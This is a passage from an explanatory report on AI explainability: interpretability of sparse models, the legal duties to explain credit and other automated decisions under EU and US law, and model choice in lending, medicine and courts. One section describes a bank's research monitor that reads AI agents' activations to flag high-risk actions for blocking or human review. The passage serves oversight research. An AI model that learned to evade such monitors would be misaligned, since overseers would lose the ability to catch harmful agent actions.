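Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that current hardware is designed for full tables of numbers. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

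The explanations also take a lot of work. Researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen ones that looked simple. In the bracket circuit, the main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and tracing the circuit without knowing the task in advance would probably be difficult. For harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

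A possible way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, Gao and colleagues gave the models text that began with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's activation that represented whether the mark was single or double. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. This suggests that a readable sparse model could help explain a dense one, but both models had only four layers.

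### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. But the search for small circuits could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori tried it on a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned this rule. The equivalent real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

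In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right word is "him" because it refers to Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. In such sentences, a circuit can get the answer from the gender of the first name, or from the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have been using something like the first method, but many of the circuits Drori found were almost always wrong in them.

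Drori concludes that the search method is at fault, not sparse training. Drori also deleted nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their averages, which gives smaller circuits and may make them less faithful. Still, the nonsense task shows that a small, readable circuit can get the right answers and be a false explanation. The bracket circuit is more convincing because it also predicted errors in the full model.

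### One weight at a time

Circuits are also limited to explaining a node's role in a single task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a short description of a single weight can hold across all of a model's usual inputs.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 short computer programs, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a guess, they removed the weight everywhere except where the guess applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

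$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where L is the model's prediction error with the weight restored only where the guess applies, with the weight intact, and with it removed everywhere. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the guess didn't apply. A guess passed if the first test repaired at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes empty guesses such as "always".

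Many guesses worked on one sample of new text but not reliably on others, so the last column counts only the weights whose descriptions held up across ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

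The percentages cover only nonzero weights. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same design and training text. Sparse training made single weights much easier to describe, but most still had no reliable description. The true share of weights that can be reliably described may be somewhat higher, since the programs could test only nearby words and couldn't express conditions such as "this phrase refers to a person".

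In OpenAI's model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and several of them matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. A single label for the neuron would have hidden this. But the descriptions of the weights cover only when each one matters, not what effect it has. A lender could learn from such a description that a weight matters whenever a file mentions a missed payment, but not whether it counts for or against the applicant.

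## What explanations does the law require of automated decisions?

A lender may have to explain why it refused an applicant even if it can't tell whether a missed payment counted for or against them. Its obligations depend mainly on where the applicant lives and how much a person was involved in the decision. EU law gives many applicants a right to an explanation if they ask for one, while US law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s.

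### The GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for people or affect them about as seriously. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

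Article 15(1)(h) adds a right for anyone subject to such a decision to get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding by itself, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether people could demand an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system.

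When a lender buys scores from a credit agency, both companies could also try to avoid the two articles. The agency could say that it only calculated a number, and the lender could say that one of its staff made the decision without knowing where the number came from. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore can't avoid Article 22 on the grounds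 that a person at the bank approved the decision.

### CK and the €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her more, and the agency appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but told her nothing further. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough.

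CK took the city to court, and the court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

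The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) does give people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how lenders usually treat missed payments would not be enough if the model had treated them differently. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court's main argument was that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

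The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation was complex. The imaginary lender's one-sentence rule might well meet that standard, since anyone can follow it. A file of a billion parameters would not, and a full map of the features and connections inside a network probably wouldn't either, however accurate it was.

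The Court's one concrete suggestion was that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could write to an applicant with an income of 28,000 that an income of 30,000 would have led to approval, but that a record without the missed payment would not. These counterfactuals are useful, but a lender that looked only at income could send the same letter, even though it applies a different rule. A few counterfactuals therefore probably do not always convey the "principles actually applied", and the Court did not say that they do.

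The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true, since a company could otherwise supply a false one. The CJEU's answer contains no general right to check this. CK may see her personal data and the credit profile that the phone operator relied on. If that profile differs from the favourable result she received, the agency has to explain why. But if the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the agency must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see.

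*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, says a country can't have a rule that generally denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Austria had such a rule. The authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case, and the person must learn at least something. This arrangement may be better for checking faithfulness than giving CK everything, because an authority can hire an expert to rerun the model on altered data.

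The GDPR may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported in July that a proposal to amend it still had to go through the legislative process and that disagreement among member states had delayed a vote.

### Consumer loans since November 2026

Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, applies whenever the assessment of someone's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer doesn't have to show that a machine made the decision alone. They can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

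EU member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law and must apply the new rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). A lender therefore has to check the exact wording in each country where it operates. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

This removes most of the doubt about whether a decision was "solely" automated when an officer reads a model's score and then refuses the loan. The directive doesn't define a good explanation any more precisely than the GDPR. National courts will probably look to the CK judgment, because both laws refer to the logic of the processing.

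### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems listed in Annex III, such as those for assessing loan applications and screening job applicants, and AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. The act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it.

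Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets out providers' duties to deployers. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that state, among other things, its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The act therefore doesn't clearly forbid a system without this ability, as long as deployers can interpret its output in some other way.

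Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A loan officer who can't tell why an applicant's score is low will find it hard to know when to overrule it.

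In the EU's AI Act, only Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. But the article applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, so it will probably matter more to job applicants than to borrowers. AI in medical devices isn't covered unless it also appears in Annex III, so most patients whose scans a model reads can't use Article 86.

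BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations that had campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This reading explains what the right is for, but "main elements" is vague. A deployer might claim that "your credit score was too low" is the main element of a refusal, which would give the applicant almost nothing to challenge.

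### The delay of 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards became available, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

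Existing systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A lender could therefore keep using an old, poorly documented credit model after December 2027 without breaching Article 13 or 14, though it would still have to give explanations under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

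The start date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The delay doesn't mention its chapter, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that the remaining provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. On that reading, people can already demand explanations. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also refers to the whole act, not just to the postponed duties. An applicant could reply that Annex III names credit assessment directly, so the right applies without the classification rules. The deployer seems to have the stronger argument until December 2027, but only a court can settle the point.

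### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons, or to tell them they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these to be the principal reasons. A lender can't merely cite its internal policies or state that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with credit. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The commentary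 sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

It also accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. A lender can cite the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for people who just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The earlier points version of the loan rule, in which income counts double and approval takes three points, illustrates both methods. Suppose, as before, that the eight combinations of answers are equally common.

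| Factor | This applicant | Average for people with exactly 3 points | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt ratio | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By either method, income has the largest shortfall and missed payments the next largest. A lender that gives two reasons would therefore cite the missed payment, although it would have refused the loan even if the applicant had made that payment. These methods identify what lowered the applicant's score relative to other people's, while the CJEU suggested explaining what would have changed the result. An applicant who received both kinds of explanation could reasonably think one was wrong.

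The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied the rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that explanations computed after training are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if it isn't the real one. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

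Such guidance has become less dependable. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, and it can withdraw a circular much more easily than it can change a regulation. But circulars only interpret the law. The act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, whether or not these two circulars remain in effect.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers cases where the lender's reason is a score from another company. The lender must tell the applicant the score it used and the key factors that lowered it, but not the formula.

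### Duties to supervisors and doctors

Some rules require explanations that the person affected may never see. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers the models, including AI, that federally regulated banks and insurers use. These institutions should keep a list of their models, rate the risk of each, document how it works, have it independently reviewed and monitor it in use. They should do more for riskier models. The guideline doesn't give refused applicants a right to reasons, although a bank that has followed it should find reasons easier to give.

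Explanations of a medical device's decisions are mainly for doctors. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles, which aren't binding, recommend that developers tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available.

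US law also gives developers an incentive to make their software's recommendations explainable. Some programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices, and so avoid device regulation, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and isn't meant to rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so developers of the models that are hardest to explain don't have this incentive.

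### Who is owed what

None of these texts requires an intrinsically interpretable model. The CJEU's ruling allows a company to use a complicated model if it can explain what the model did with the person's data. The CFPB's 2022 circular comes closest to banning opaque models, but it would permit one if the lender could state its reasons accurately and check them. The lender bears the risk that its explanations turn out to be false.

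| Source of the duty | Who is owed it | What they are owed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | The logic: the procedure and principles actually applied | Since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing | An explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a human review | Since 20 November 2026, through national law |
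| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | Documentation and the means to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
| Regulation B | A US applicant whom a lender refuses | Specific principal reasons | Now |
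| Guideline E-23 | The Canadian banking regulator | Documentation, review and monitoring | From 1 May 2027 |
| Device transparency principles | Doctors and other users | Documentation, with the logic when available | Since 2024, not binding |

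## Which kind of model and explanation suits credit, medicine and criminal justice?

These laws don't prescribe a type of model, so lenders, hospitals and courts have to choose one. The choice depends largely on why people need an explanation. A credit applicant who believes a refusal was a mistake wants it overturned, while one who accepts it wants to know what to change before applying again. A doctor wants to catch a wrong diagnosis in time. After someone has been harmed, a court wants to know who was responsible.

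Researchers rarely start from such purposes. *Position* (2026), which calls for better foundations in the field, used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

| Purpose | What the person needs to find out | What would help |
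|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Whether this decision was wrong | The data on file, the result with corrected data, and a chance to add evidence |
| Changing one's prospects | Which achievable change would lead to approval | A counterfactual that the lender will honour |
| Catching errors | Whether this output is wrong | Something that is quicker to check than doing the task again |
| Assigning responsibility | Who chose the model, the inputs and the cutoff, and what they knew | Documentation, and a record of how people used the output |

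### Contesting a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe this in advance. The best it can do with the inputs x is

$$d(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(Y=1\mid X=x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

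where 1 means approval, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and τ is the cutoff that the lender has chosen. In practice, the lender uses a model's estimate of the probability and whatever data it has on file, and either could be wrong. An applicant can therefore argue that the correct probability, given the correct data, would have led to approval. A stronger argument is that they would in fact repay.

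Counterfactuals, LIME and anchors don't establish either claim. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns 29,900 and says it would have approved them at 30,000. The applicant may feel that two such similar people should get the same decision. If they're right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises the applicant's score, which seems absurd. The model's estimates are then probably off somewhere near the applicant, but the refusal could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when these explanations conflict with sound rules of thumb, the conflict reveals at most an error somewhere near the case being explained.

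Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, one of which is wrong data. If a typing error has turned an income of 38,000 into 28,000, the applicant needs to see the figure on file and find out what the model would do with the right one. They therefore want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

Another is relevant evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. They support this by proving that an ideal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than an ideal model with less.

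The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. At least 30 of the models must be wrong about this person, but they may be the 30 that approve, so the split doesn't show that the lender was wrong to refuse. It does show that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

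Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that standard explanations alone aren't an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. They read the regulation as arguably giving people access to all three kinds of evidence, which goes further than the CJEU's ruling in the CK case. They acknowledge that providing this evidence would be expensive and could expose trade secrets, but reply that a lender that can't support challenges to its decisions should perhaps not automate them.

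Their argument concerns mistakes about who will repay, and deliberately leaves ethical objections aside. An explanation can be enough to support an ethical objection. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals for two black students changed the students' race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. A student could object to that even if the predictions were accurate.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that errors can also come from outside the model's logic. It adds that when a person makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to understand how that person used the model's recommendation.

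An applicant who accepts the refusal needs to know what to change. Freiesleben and colleagues use "recourse" for changes that lead the lender to approve the loan and the applicant to repay it. Clearing a debt could do both. Moving to a postcode that the model scores higher might win approval without making repayment more likely, so a lender shouldn't recommend it even if the counterfactual is accurate.

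### Explanations from an opponent

Lenders and applicants often want different things from an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this conflict makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes. Usually no explanation method or setting is uniquely correct, so the lender can pick whichever gives a convenient result, and an applicant can't detect this from the lender's letter. A supervisor with access to the model could detect it, but could also test the model directly.

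Research on explanation methods also doesn't match legal requirements well. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from data protection, fiduciary duties, product safety and liability law. Each area required explanations with different properties, and existing methods didn't fully satisfy these requirements, especially in showing whether an explanation is correct and how much confidence it deserves. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a newer systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

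*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the act's duties, with a legal expert's help, into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marks each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. It then ranks explanation methods against these requirements. The ranking could help a company choose a method, but a highly ranked method can still give a false explanation of a particular refusal.

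Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, goes further and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they comply with the law formally but have no real effect. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. He argues that even the model's source code and parameters would not tell consumers what they could do. He wants lenders to give a justification instead, one that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision.

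The comparison with judges overlooks that a higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's stated reasons are bad. If a lender could defeat every objection by producing a new justification, its reasons would explain nothing. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. This increases the danger, because language models can write a convincing argument for almost any decision. The CJEU also requires an account of the principles "actually applied". A justification should therefore supplement a faithful explanation, and the lender should have to reconsider the refusal if the stated ground turns out to be false.

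### The dispute in medicine

Doctors and patients usually both want a correct diagnosis and a treatment that works. The main dispute in medicine is whether explanations help to achieve this. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors have often used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked justified their use. London would likewise have hospitals rely on careful tests of an AI system's accuracy for each specific use, because insisting on a less accurate model that people can understand could harm patients.

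Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, reach a similar conclusion because they doubt current explanation methods. A heat map may highlight part of a lung in an X-ray, but it doesn't show what the model detected there. Doctors are likely to assume the model detected what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues see a use for explanations in auditing and debugging models, but for individual patients they would rely on thorough testing.

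Rudin wants medical models that people can understand, as do Bektaş and Gönen. The best argument for their side is the pneumonia case, in which a doctor could see a misleading pattern that accuracy tests would have missed. A trial that measured patients' outcomes might have exposed the pattern, but only after some people with asthma had received worse care.

However, refusing to use opaque systems could also lead to deaths. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. If these results carried over to real patients,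 relying on such physicians alone would lead to 47 more wrong diagnoses per 100 very hard cases than using the system.

MAI-DxO's results might not hold in real practice, because the cases were simulated and a generalist would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist. The study also didn't compare MAI-DxO with an understandable model of similar ability. But no such model seems to exist for open-ended diagnosis, so the realistic alternative to MAI-DxO is a doctor working without it.

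Doctors can often check a diagnosis without knowing how a system reached it, for instance by ordering another test. Lenders can't check their refusals this way, because they never find out which of the people they refused would have repaid. This makes tested accuracy a better substitute for explanation in diagnosis than in lending. When a hospital predicts risk from a table of age, test results and medical history, an additive model may be as accurate as an opaque one, in which case there is little reason to accept the opaque one.

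Adding a fluent explanation to an opaque model could be worse than leaving the model unexplained. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that predicts diabetes with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A language model with access to medical texts makes its own prediction from the same patient data and explains that prediction. The system shows this explanation only if the two predictions agree.

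In preliminary tests, the random forest was correct for 75% of patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. So when they agreed, both were wrong about 22% of the time. In those cases, the clinician would see a well-sourced explanation for a wrong answer. Even when both are right, the explanation describes why the language model might predict diabetes, which may not be why the random forest did.

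### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Experiments with doctors give little evidence that explanations protect against a model's mistakes. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Some saw the relevant part of the image marked, and others saw a comparison with images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked images and 85.3% with the comparisons. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. All the physicians saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without them.

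Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did include a group that saw AI predictions without explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows, in percentage points, how the predictions changed the clinicians' accuracy from a baseline of 73.0%.

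| Predictions | Without explanations | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| From a biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have alerted clinicians to the bias, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. But with the biased models, the heat maps made a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This may explain why heat maps disappoint. A person can quickly see that a marked path runs through a wall, but a doctor has to read the X-ray again to check what a heat map implies about a lung.

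Being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A loan officer might likewise do better with a warning that an application is unusual than with a breakdown of every score.

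### Monitoring AI agents at a bank

Some errors are serious enough that a bank wants to catch them before the model acts. Barclays has been testing a way to do this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling external tools, such as a database or a trading system. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, read the model's activations just before each step, average them over the last 32 tokens and pass them through sparse autoencoders. One probe then estimates whether the agent needs a tool, and another estimates whether its next action is low, medium or high risk. For example, looking something up is usually low-risk, while sending a message outside the bank is high-risk. The bank could then allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review.

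Tatsat and Shater tested the method on two open models. Probes on the raw activations predicted better, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the autoencoder's latents because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. To see which latents mattered, they set some to zero and reran the probe. They didn't rerun the agent, and they acknowledge that the test shows what the monitor relies on, not what makes the agent act. Knowing what the monitor relies on is enough for an alarm, which the bank can judge by how many bad actions it catches, but it wouldn't be enough to tell a customer why the agent refused them a loan. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, describes the system as a research setup, so it may not yet be monitoring any live business.

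### Courts and public authorities

In a criminal case, the two sides have opposing interests by design, and defendants must be able to challenge the evidence against them. Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, warn that opaque systems in courts can prevent this. Górski notes that American courts nevertheless accepted the secrecy of COMPAS because the judge had separate grounds for the decision. That is a good answer only if the COMPAS score made no difference, because otherwise the separate grounds are only part of the explanation.

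Predictions of reoffending use tables of noisy data, and simple models seem to do well on them, as the comparison with COMPAS suggested. A published points system is therefore the better choice for courts. Defendants can check their own record and recalculate the total, and their lawyers can dispute whether an item belongs in the system. Defendants can't change their age or past convictions, so counterfactuals are of little use to them unless the system also counts things such as progress in rehabilitation.

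Public authorities must also make decisions using letters and other free text, which a points system can't process. For benefit claims, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes having a language model extract facts such as income, employment and residence. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by stated probabilities, would then determine whether the claimant is eligible.

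Experts and officials would approve the network beforehand, so a claimant could dispute a particular fact or connection and would know who was responsible for it. The weak point, as Leonelli says, is translating text into facts. If the language model misread a letter, the rest of the calculation would be wrong even though every step of it was transparent.

### One refusal, three systems

Suppose an applicant has two jobs, paying 28,000 and 10,000, but the lender's file lists only the first. The applicant has a debt ratio of 0.3 and one missed payment. Under the lender's rule, the true income of 38,000 would be enough for approval. Whether the applicant can find and correct the mistake depends on which system the lender uses.

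Under the additive score from earlier, in which income counts double and approval requires three points, the applicant has one point. If the letter includes the scorecard and the data, the applicant can see that the file is missing 10,000 of income and that the correct total is three. They can also see that a clean payment record without the extra income would have raised the total only to two.

The lender could instead use an **opaque network with SHAP**. If the network makes the same decisions as the scorecard, the SHAP scores are the ones calculated earlier: −5/12 for income, +1/12 for the debt ratio and −1/24 for the missed payment. These suggest that income mattered most, but they don't show that the correct income would lead to approval, or that the missed payment made no difference. The lender has to rerun the network to find out. The applicant will notice the missing job only if the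 letter also states the income on file, which the SHAP scores don't include.

In a **concept bottleneck** model, a network reads the applicant's bank statements and gives values of 0.1 for "sufficient income", 0.9 for "low debts" and 0.2 for "reliable payments". The lender doubles the first value, adds the other two and approves applicants who score at least 2.5. This applicant scores 1.3. Once the applicant provides statements from the second job, a loan officer can raise the income value to 1, bringing the score to 3.1. Raising only the payment value to 1 would give 2.1, so the missed payment didn't decide the outcome. But the numbers don't show whether the income value was low because of the missing salary or something else in the statements, such as payments to a betting company.

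| Who checks | Additive score | Opaque network with SHAP | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The data, every point and the effect of any change | The data, if the letter includes it | The concept values and how they add up, but not where they came from |
| Lender | Whether the points predict repayment | Whether a cited reason holds when it reruns the network | Whether officers agree with the concept values, and whether deleting irrelevant payments changes them |
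| Supervisor | The complete rule | Sampled decisions and the choice of SHAP settings, with access to the network | The final calculation, and leakage if it has access to the network and labelled statements |

For an ordinary application form, the additive score is the best of the three unless tests show it predicts repayment substantially worse. A lender that uses an opaque network should send applicants the data on file and the results of actual reruns of the network instead of SHAP scores. A concept bottleneck makes sense when the evidence consists of documents, provided the lender tests for leakage before citing a concept as a reason.

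Whichever system it uses, the lender also has to let the applicant submit evidence of the second job, because an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the applicant's file is incomplete.
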